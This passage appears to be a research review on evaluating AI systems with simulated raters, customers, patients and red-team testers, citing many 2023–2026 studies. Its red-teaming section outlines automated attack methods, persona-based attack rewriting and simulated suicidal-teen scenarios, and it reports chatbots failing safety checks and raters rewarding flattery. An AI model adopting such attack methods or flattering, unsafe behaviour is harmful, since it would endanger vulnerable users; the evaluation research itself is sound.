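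Response times are also useful when a company can't link choices to individual customers. If 60% of customers pick mint over cinnamon, every customer may slightly prefer mint, or about 60% may love mint while the rest love cinnamon. Mint alone would satisfy nearly everybody in the first case, but the company should sell both flavours in the second. The totals are the same in both cases, but customers decide about twice as fast in the second.

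However, cautious people may choose slowly even when their preferences are strong. A cautious customer with *a* = 2 and *v* = 2 also takes 1.0 units on average, although she picks her favourite more than 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore need several choices from each person, or another way to estimate caution. Distraction and slow reading can also slow responses, as they do in surveys.

AI researchers have begun to use response times to learn people's preferences. Earlier examples include *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025). *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model cannot always infer what a new person values from their choices alone, and shows how response times can solve the problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*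 (2026) presents a way to estimate a group's average preference from anonymous choices and their timing. It also points out that the standard datasets of human feedback on AI answers do not include response times, although they would be easy to record.

That omission matters more as models replace human raters, because developers can still start timing people, but a simulated rater has no human decision time to record.

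### Simulated raters of AI answers

AI developers commonly decide which answers to reward in training by having a rater pick the better of two answers to the same question. In 2023 AlpacaFarm, a system for simulating this process, provided early evidence that model raters could approximate human feedback. Model raters are now a normal part of training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave models nearly the same instructions as its human raters, along with up to eight examples of rated pairs, and had them label more pairs.

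Whether such raters agree well with people depends partly on the standard of comparison. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 scored 0.48 against the majority vote of human experts on suggested design improvements, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.59. Pairs of experts averaged 0.72, so the study reports GPT-5.5's score as 82% of human agreement.

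This comparison favors the model, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks and so is easier to agree with than a single expert. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made a fairer comparison for ratings of software. They set aside one human rater at a time, measured that person's agreement with the median of the others, and measured the model's agreement the same way. On all three sets of ratings, the model the original researchers had found to be the best rater did worse overall than the people. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement.

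People often disagreed in these studies. When six raters scored how well descriptions of code changes explained the reason for the change, all six gave the same score to only 21% of the descriptions. Models sometimes seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, but He and colleagues found a similar advantage for a human rater whose scores they had not used to select those items. Raters are bound to look inconsistent on items chosen because those raters disagreed.

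Many disagreements between raters are about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of AI answers and could call a tie. When two raters differed, 63% of the time one had called a tie and the other had chosen a winner. When both chose a winner, they agreed fairly well. A dataset that keeps only the winning answer would make a near-tie look like a clear preference. A tie can mean that the rater found both answers equally good or that they couldn't decide, and a long hesitation would help distinguish the two.

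Adding more simulated raters doesn't necessarily help. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in AI answers, the majority vote of eight models predicted people's choices less well than one small model trained on human preferences. Models with similar tendencies can all make the same mistake. There is also no single human verdict to match, since *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large differences between groups of human raters in how they label the same item.

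All these raters judged answers on behalf of people in general. Kirk and colleagues tested whether a model could judge on behalf of one person. They gave GPT-4o each participant's demographic facts and written values, and had it repeat the experiment as that person's digital twin:

| | Picked the person's favourite of four models |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% |
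| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The twins did much better as a group, and their overall scores for the four models had a correlation of at least 0.98 with people's. But a high correlation is not hard to reach with only four models, and the twins that were given people's conversations still put the top two in the wrong order. That comparison mattered most to Kirk and colleagues, who wanted to know whether training a model on one person's preferences was better than training it on everyone's.

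Presentation order also affected the twins' rankings far more than people's. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model shown as best in 44.9% of trials and the last model shown as best in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Developers can shuffle the order so that no model benefits overall, but that doesn't reveal which model the person would have preferred.

The simulated twins did reproduce some human weaknesses. They favoured longer and more flattering answers about as much as people did, so a developer could not avoid rewarding flattery by using simulated raters. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect more advanced simulators to do better.

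### When a model asks the questions

If people form preferences while answering questions, a good questioner might help them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) had a language model question people about what they wanted, then tested how well the model could predict their decisions. It covered recommending content, handling email addresses and making moral judgements. The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the people.

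Interactive questioning worked better than asking nothing or having people label examples from a fixed set, both in the simulation and with real people. The simulated results predicted which methods would work well with real people for content and email, but not for moral judgements. Simulated people may therefore be good enough for weeding out poor questions about which articles somebody likes to read, but they are a risky guide to how people respond when a question makes them think about right and wrong.

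The simulation also could not measure how much effort the questions demanded. The researchers timed the human participants but had to count conversation turns for the simulated ones. A question that takes someone a minute of hard thought therefore counts the same as one they answer at once.

When a person says "um, it depends", the questioner can ask what it depends on, and the person may work out her preference by answering. To test whether a questioner can help people do this, developers need participants who have not made up their minds. They could ask each participant the same question before and after the conversation, and again a few weeks later, to see whether the questioner helped her reach a lasting view or merely talked her into one.

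## AI agents tested with people and with simulated users

τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 at an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a man wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home, both of which he bought online. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he wants to exchange only the thermostat.

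A user simulator normally plays the customer from written instructions. The agent cannot see these, so it has to find out what the customer wants, and it must follow the company's rules. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the company's database is in the one correct final state. The program also searches the agent's messages for the right text to check that the agent told the customer everything the task calls for, as Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Simulation*. The agent must pass both checks and gets no partial credit.

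If the customer never mentions the thermostat, the agent cannot exchange it and fails. The agent's score therefore depends partly on how well the customer explains what he wants, so a simulated customer who explains this better than people do will raise the score.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by recruiting 451 adults in the United States to play the customers and type messages to an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the customers with the same agent. The people and the models also filled in a survey about the service.

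Zhou and colleagues combined the results into the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100:

- **Communication style** covers features such as the length and politeness of messages.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions, pushback, and words of doubt or certainty.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
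- **Outcome** compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people.
- **Ratings** compares the model's survey answers with people's answers about the same conversations.

The first four scores compare rates. If a feature appears at rate *M* in the simulator's messages and *H* in people's, its score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

A simulator that does something twice as often as people, or half as often, scores 67. For the outcome score, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, averaged the gaps in success rate across the levels, weighted by the number of tasks, and subtracted the result from 1. If a simulator makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard, the errors therefore don't cancel out in the score.

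| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcome | Ratings | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

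The top row compares the three groups of people with each other, so 92.7 is about the best score to expect from a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, with 76.0. The models were weakest on style, where none scored above 60.8.

Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

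The people in this comparison may communicate more smoothly than real customers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether participants had played their roles properly, and kept only the conversations it passed. A researcher checked 51 of its decisions and found 40 of the conversations acceptable, but GPT-5 had rejected 6 of those 40. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or awkward customers, the true gap between simulators and people is wider than the index shows.

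### An easier customer

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users than with people.

One pair of conversations, about returning an air purifier, helps explain why. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only those. The agent's first search failed, and when it later asked which order the purifier was in, the person replied, "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in polite full sentences, confirmed the order number and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

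On average, 29.0% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

Agents seem to succeed even more often when newer models simulate the users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as simulators, and an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded with them 82.4–84.4% of the time. They compare this with a 63.6% success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for an older agent, and if Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap comes from the better agent.

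Simulated customers also rate the service too generously. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had already rated. On a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed, its ratings were 1.11 points higher on average than people's. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as successful.

The automatic check cannot replace these opinions, because the two often disagree. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as successes, they thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these people must have been mistaken, since customers cannot see the database, but a company would still want to know when customers leave dissatisfied.

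### Hedges where nothing is in doubt

These conversations are typed, so they contain few fillers for a simulator to leave out, and hedges are a better test. Zhou and colleagues found both too few and too many hedges in simulators' messages, so developers can't fix the problem just by asking for more.

People used words of doubt, such as "maybe" and "not sure", in 7.3% of their messages, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 3.0% for UserLM-8B, a small model trained on real users' messages. UserLM-8B used words of certainty, such as "definitely", in 10.6% of its messages, while people used them in 1.0%.

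In one task, the customer wants to exchange a luggage set for the same one in red. The person playing him opened with "Um, hi", asked whether the exchange was possible, and later asked whether it mattered that he had no order number. These doubts are reasonable because a customer doesn't know the shop's stock or procedures. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote about being cursed with bad luck and crossing its fingers, and suggested that "maybe" the account was under another email address. Zhou and colleagues say that models hedge like this even when their instructions leave no doubt about what the customer wants.

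This may be partly because τ-bench instructions often include personality traits as well as goals. A person told to play a nervous customer might ask one anxious question, while a model might sound nervous in every message. Seshadri and colleagues removed such traits from the instructions in their study to keep them from influencing either people or models.

Hedges that simulated users add could do more harm than hedges they leave out. Suppose a developer notices that simulated customers keep saying "I think I might want to return this" when they have already decided. Checking each time would take longer and annoy them, so the developer trains the agent to go ahead without checking. The agent may then do the same when a real customer says "I think it was the blue one" and is thinking of the wrong order.

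The hedge rates need some caution. Zhou and colleagues counted words from lists, so "I think you've opened the wrong order" counts as doubt even if the customer is certain. Longer messages also have more room for a hedge. If none of people's very short messages contained one, their rate in the remaining 71% of messages would be about 10.3%, rather than 7.3% overall. That would still be below GPT-4o's rate, but the gap would be much smaller.

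The index also doesn't measure where hedges occur. A simulator that hedged in a random 7.3% of its messages would get a perfect score for hedging. τ-bench is unusually well suited to testing whether simulators hedge in the right places, because its instructions list what each customer knows. Researchers could mark each detail the agent asks for as present in or absent from the instructions, then compare how often people and simulators hedge in each case. If hedges signal missing knowledge, they should be more common when the detail is absent.

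Playing an assigned role probably also changes how unsure people are, because a participant reads on the screen which thermostat she wants, while a real customer may still be deciding. All the participants lived in the United States, and 89% spoke mainly English, so their 7.3% is not a target for customers everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues tried to improve GPT-5-mini with a more detailed prompt, based on what they had learned. It told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared the two prompts on 50 tasks:

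| | People | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages with words of doubt | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the model less polite and slower to reveal information, as people are. But the model had already been hedging at close to the human rate, and the instruction to express uncertainty nearly doubled how often it hedged. Although the prompt also told it to show frustration, the model became less emotional. Its success rates also matched people's less closely. This test of one prompt on 50 tasks doesn't rule out that better prompts could work, but it shows that developers who correct one behaviour have to check the others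 again.

### Which customers do simulators represent?

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues ran the 115 shop tasks three times with each of four models as the customer, always using GPT-4o as the agent. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a difference of almost 9 percentage points. They could not tell whether the score was higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model was more capable or because it had already seen the tasks in training.

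Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 participants in most groups. Each participant completed four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had GPT-4o play both customer and agent five times on each task, and picked three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. The agent therefore succeeded 50% of the time on average with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

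The match was much worse at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of Americans on the tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and with 39.0% on those where it had succeeded with simulated customers 60% of the time.

The first of these gaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent therefore probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance, and would have done better on them in a rerun with the simulator too. This doesn't explain the gap at 60%, but that result rests on only three tasks.

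Comparisons between groups of people are more reliable, because chance in the simulated runs affects every group in the same way. Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error for each group, which is the average gap in success rate across the difficulty levels:

| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
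| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For white speakers of Standard American English, the overall success rate was almost identical to the simulated 50%. The agent served Black speakers of African American Vernacular English considerably worse, which the simulation did not show. A company that tested its agent only on the white speakers could wrongly conclude that the simulator was accurate. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups reached almost 19 points, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

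Changing the simulator's prompt reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local first name and home city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenya by 8.6. Some of these changes may be noise, since each new prompt also required a new set of simulated runs.

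The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People were vague, misunderstood things or made only part of the request. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's mistakes and overlook the customer's. A good shop assistant often catches a customer's mistake, sometimes because the customer hesitates. A simulated customer who rarely misunderstands anything gives an agent little practice at catching such mistakes.

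### Patients who leave things out

In medicine, a user's vague explanation can be dangerous. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache in a young man at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be the cause and choose one of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

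They also gave the descriptions directly to the three models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing each patient:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people who did not, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, people left something the model needed out of their first message, and they added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but people often failed to include it in their answers.

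Some people also judged the advice by its tone. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A test with simulated patients might miss this problem if those patients weigh a confident answer differently than people do.

The simulated patients reproduced neither the average nor the variation among real people. For 26 of the 30 combinations of medical problem and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people given the same description and the same chatbot disagreed with each other.

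The simulation also did not show which problems people would find hard. On problems where simulated patients chose the right action 10 percentage points more often, people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. The two groups' success rates at naming conditions were unrelated. A health service could not have used the simulation even to decide which medical problems to test on people first.

Both the people and the simulated patients worked from a written description, so neither group was describing symptoms they felt. A real patient would also have to decide which sensations were worth mentioning. The human data are from 2024, and today's models would probably do better without a human user. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help people much, since the weak point was the conversation between person and model.

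### Simulators built from real conversations

Models trained as assistants are unusually helpful when they play customers, so some developers train models to play users instead. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM-8B on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT to write the person's side. It receives only a general goal, such as getting help with a piece of code, so it has to choose its own words. It also learns when to end the conversation.

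In one test of how simulated users handle uncertainty, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A user who asked because they didn't know the answer should not be able to supply it. GPT-4o stayed in its role as the user only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o mini and 94% for UserLM-8B.

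In coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user to 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. They may be right, but they did not run these tasks with human users, and a simulator can also lower the score by playing the user badly. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task and was much more likely than GPT-4o to add requirements that were not in the task, such as a particular name for a function.

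Zhou and colleagues' results support this suspicion. In τ-bench, UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. The agent being tested did worse with UserLM-8B and three other models built to be humanlike than it did with people. They attribute this to these models' trouble following complicated instructions.

HumanLM, one of those three, is designed to reproduce the state of mind behind a person's message instead of the wording. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested scored 46.9, the lowest of all 31 models. Its name suggests that its developers built it for opinions, and an approach that works for one kind of conversation may not work for another.

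Phan and colleagues had better data on what users were thinking, because their simulator, MIMESIS, learned partly from people who explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. It writes a private thought before each message. They also trained it in 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. They report that it does better than the leading general models on Zhou and colleagues' index.

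A simulator could learn from data of this kind when people tend to hedge, which it could not learn from word counts. By the information argument, though, the model still derives the private thought from its inputs, so the thought may be a good guess at what such a customer would think, but it adds no evidence about any particular customer.

*RealUserSim* (2026) extracted 7,275 profiles from real conversations and gave them to ordinary models, without training a new one. Each profile contains facts about the person, instructions for behaving like them and examples of what they wrote, according to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026). The profiles raised the rate at which the simulators matched real users' behaviour from 24.2% to 45.3%. Instructions that researchers wrote by hand led to exaggerated behaviour that differed a lot between models. That fits what happened when Zhou and colleagues told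 GPT-5-mini to express uncertainty.

### Can simulators still rank agents?

Zhou and colleagues value simulators for fast, repeatable experiments and do not want developers to give them up. A developer can change one line of an agent's instructions and rerun every task with the same simulated customers, which would be slow and expensive with people. Inflated scores do little harm if the developer only wants to know which version is better and the simulator inflates both versions' scores equally.

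That condition can easily fail. Suppose two agents get these results:

| | With simulated customers | With people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A, which acts at once | 80% | 66% |
| Agent B, which asks questions first | 76% | 69% |

Suppose a developer uses simulated customers to choose between agent A, which asks no questions, and agent B, which does. The simulated customers volunteer everything, so agent B's questions only waste time and give it more chances to make mistakes. Real customers give some details only when asked, so agent B would do better with them, but the test would lead the developer to choose agent A.

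Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent, as did Seshadri and colleagues, so neither study tested whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as people do. SimulatorArena is better suited to that question because it contains 909 conversations between people and 18 AI assistants on maths and writing tasks. According to Zhou and colleagues, its main finding is that simulators matched people's ratings more closely when given a profile of the user.

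A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), compared six simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents to make things such as web apps and games. SimulatorArena's simulator produced the ranking of agents closest to the real users' ranking. Another simulator behaved more like the users, both overall and in individual sessions, so a simulator that resembles people more closely is not always better for choosing between agents. However, a language model classified the reactions of both real and simulated users, and any consistent mistake it made could bring the two rankings closer together.

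Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested how well several sets of measures detect faults in simulated users, by deliberately introducing ten faults. Some simulated users approved broken work, some forgot their requirements, and some favoured a particular agent by excusing its errors. The behavioural index from the τ-bench study detected none of the ten faults, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. None of these four detected the favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked. A new set of measures detected all ten, but its designers had also chosen the faults.

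One fault, cutting conversations short, improved some scores. The normal simulators wrote more messages than real users, so the shortened conversations looked more human in length, although the simulated users no longer had time to inspect the work.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running all the tasks with simulators and having people complete a smaller selection, with easy and hard tasks from every area, to see whether the ranking holds. A developer would need about 3,800 independent human conversations per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between agent A's 66% and agent B's 69% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 495 conversations per agent, the number Zhou and colleagues collected for their single agent, the developer would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points.

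## Red-teaming with human and simulated testers

A company about to release a chatbot for teenagers may want to know whether any message could make the chatbot give dangerous advice, and how often it will fail the teenagers who use it. Red-teaming can help answer either question, but the second requires much more of a simulated tester.

One failing message is enough to show that a chatbot can fail. The developer can send it again to reproduce the failure and start on a repair. This works whether a person or a language model wrote the message, so a simulated tester can be useful even if it behaves unlike any real person. But if the tester finds no failures, that proves little, because a real user may try something it didn't.

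To learn how often a chatbot fails its users, testers have to resemble those users, in the right proportions. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 10% of users who say plainly that they are in danger and to 50% of those who only hint at it (the figures are invented):

| | Chatbot responds badly | Share of simulated users | Share of real users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says it plainly | 10% | 80% | 30% |
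| Hints at it | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Overall failure rate | – | 18% | 38% |

Every failure in this simulation is genuine, and the company would still expect fewer than half as many as it is going to get.

### How testing became automated

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to make a model behave badly and left the method largely to them. The same year, Ethan Perez and colleagues trained a language model to write the test messages. Researchers have since turned mostly to automation. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 were manual and 190 automated.

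Besides speed and cost, the main reason to automate red-teaming is that the work can harm the people who do it, as Pendse and colleagues documented. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an automated method, adds that the burden is heavier for testers from marginalised communities, whose experience makes them especially good at recognising harmful content. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang and Suh (2025) accept that automation can spare testers secondary trauma, but warn that relying on it too heavily can take away the freedom of action that makes expert testers effective.

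People still decide what an automated test looks for. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing only the instructions to the simulated tester. The attacks' success rates depended on how long the instructions were, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm. A low success rate may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the safety of the system. The original instructions came from exercises with human testers, but only models followed them in this experiment, so it doesn't show that people would respond to the changes in the same way.

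### What people and programs find

In an ideal comparison, people and simulated testers would examine the same AI system, and researchers would record how many faults each group found, how serious the faults were, and how many both groups found. None of the studies below does all of this with simulated testers.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) has the most data, with over 200,000 attempts at security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with just under half for manual ones. Only about one user in 20 automated anything, and those who did may already have been more skilled. The challenges also had a definite goal, which suits a program that can keep trying variations.

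The best figures on severity and overlap come from the neighbouring field of software security. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared 20 people who looked for security holes with a language model's help and 20 who looked without it. The aided participants found an average of 9.4 serious faults each, against 4.1 for the unaided. As a group, the aided participants found 58 faults that the unaided group missed, but the unaided group found 16 that the aided group missed, 11 of them serious. Any two groups of 20 people would each find something the other missed, so the 16 are not all due to working without a model. The model was also helping people, not replacing them. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the more productive method finds everything the other does.

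NIST (2025), the American government's standards agency, separated the two aims more clearly. In a pilot study it tested chatbot applications in three ways: with a fixed script of questions, with red-teamers told to break the application's rules, and with people told to use it for something they wanted. It scored the risk from 0 to 10:

| Application | Scripted questions | Red-teamers | Ordinary use |
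| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Guide to TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. A script cannot react as a simulated tester can, but its results show how much the scores depend on who asks the questions. The scripted questions made the travel planner look nearly harmless and the meal planner by far the most dangerous, probably because the script kept asking for the same barbecue with a different awkward dietary condition each time.

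Ordinary users, who were not trying to break the TV guide, gave it a worse score than the red-teamers did because both groups' scores included the testers' own opinions. Based on the outside annotators' scores alone, the red-teamers' conversations were slightly riskier (3.75 against 3.58). The people who had wanted to avoid spoilers minded most, and a scripted test has no participants to report such reactions.

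People can also find serious faults without looking for them. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The study's simulated patients, whose choices varied far less than the human participants' did, gave little sign of such inconsistency.

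### Giving the tester a persona

Some developers try to make simulated testers more varied by giving each one a persona, which is a profile of an invented person. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, had GPT-4o rewrite test messages from the point of view of a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. They either wrote the personas themselves or had the model generate a suitable one for each message, and they tested six models:

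| Persona | Successful attacks | Variety of wording (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.3% | 0.59 |
| Two handwritten experts | 21–26% | 0.55–0.58 |
| Two handwritten ordinary users | 13–14% | 0.57–0.63 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.67 |

Expert personas found more failures, and generated personas of ordinary users produced the most varied messages. But variety was measured by word repetition, so the result doesn't show that the ordinary users found different kinds of fault. The gains also depend on the model under test. An earlier version of the work, also called *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), tested only GPT-4o, where the best persona raised the success rate by 144%. In the later version, the best gain across the six models was 68%.

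These results are useful for finding failures, but they provide little evidence about real yoga instructors or mothers at home, the two ordinary users in the experiment. This is because the persona changed the voice of the message, but each simulated user was still trying to get something harmful out of the model. Deng, Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of people's lived experience.

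They then had 11 professionals write personas of their own. Ten included a persona based on themselves, and the messages the system produced from these surprised them. One described some as "not necessarily things I would do or say", but still useful for finding faults. This comment is fairly direct evidence that the system did not simulate the person.

In the sessions, human testers who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to push towards harmful content than those who wrote about an invented character, and one kept pulling back because it "felt too close". Nothing a simulated tester writes reflects on a real person, so it may explore faults that people avoid out of embarrassment.

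### Simulated patients and teenagers

The case for simulation is strongest in red-teaming, because it would be irresponsible to send suicidal teenagers to a chatbot to find out whether it fails them. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios, each with an opening message and facts the teenager could reveal later, and GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager.

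When the chatbot offered help, set a limit or asked about something the teenager had not mentioned, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager. The teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. This design can isolate the effect of a single reply, which a study with people cannot do because a participant cannot have the same conversation twice with one reply changed.

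The chatbots' failure rates depended on how the teenager replied. Without special instructions, chatbots were 17.6 percentage points more likely to fail to discourage emotional dependence when the teenager turned down outside help. When the teenager objected to a limit, the failure rate rose by about 12 points for diagnosing mental health conditions and about 10 points for advice on medication. Telling the chatbots that the user was a teenager and that safety came first reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%.

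Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, and scenarios had about nine versions on average, so 43.3% is not the chance that a chatbot will fail a particular parent's child. If a chatbot failed in 10% of conversations, independently each time, it would fail at least one of nine versions 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). The actual increase is smaller because versions of the same scenario have much in common, but this way of counting is still better for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur.

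The mix of simulated users can be just as far from the real one. *VERA-MH* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, has 100 personas. Its designers gave 90 of them some level of risk and assigned their other characteristics randomly and independently. That covers many combinations, but among real people isolation, money troubles and access to care tend to be correlated. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes its simulated users as a way to stress-test chatbots, not as calibrated twins of real patients.

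Researchers mostly check realism by asking clinicians:

- For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians rated ten conversations. All 12 ratings of the simulator that the researchers chose were "very realistic" or "mostly realistic". No teenagers checked it.
- *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians found a small set of early simulated users highly realistic. In a larger check of 90 conversations, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, obtained mixed ratings, both for realism and for whether users disclosed as much or as little as intended.
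- In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients scored 4.27 for whether their stories made clinical sense but 3.63 for whether they felt authentic.

The last result suggests that a model can reproduce the content of a case more easily than the way a person would describe it. All these ratings are impressions of realism, made without comparison to what real people in distress had typed. Clinicians know how patients talk in a consulting room, but the same people may write differently to a chatbot.

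Bentley and colleagues' clinicians agreed well with each other, and with an automated judge, about whether the chatbots had behaved safely. But people can agree that a chatbot mishandled a patient even if no real patient would have written those messages. *SimAI* (2026), which builds simulated patients from published case reports, describes safety findings as "conditional on its validity", where "its" refers to the simulator.

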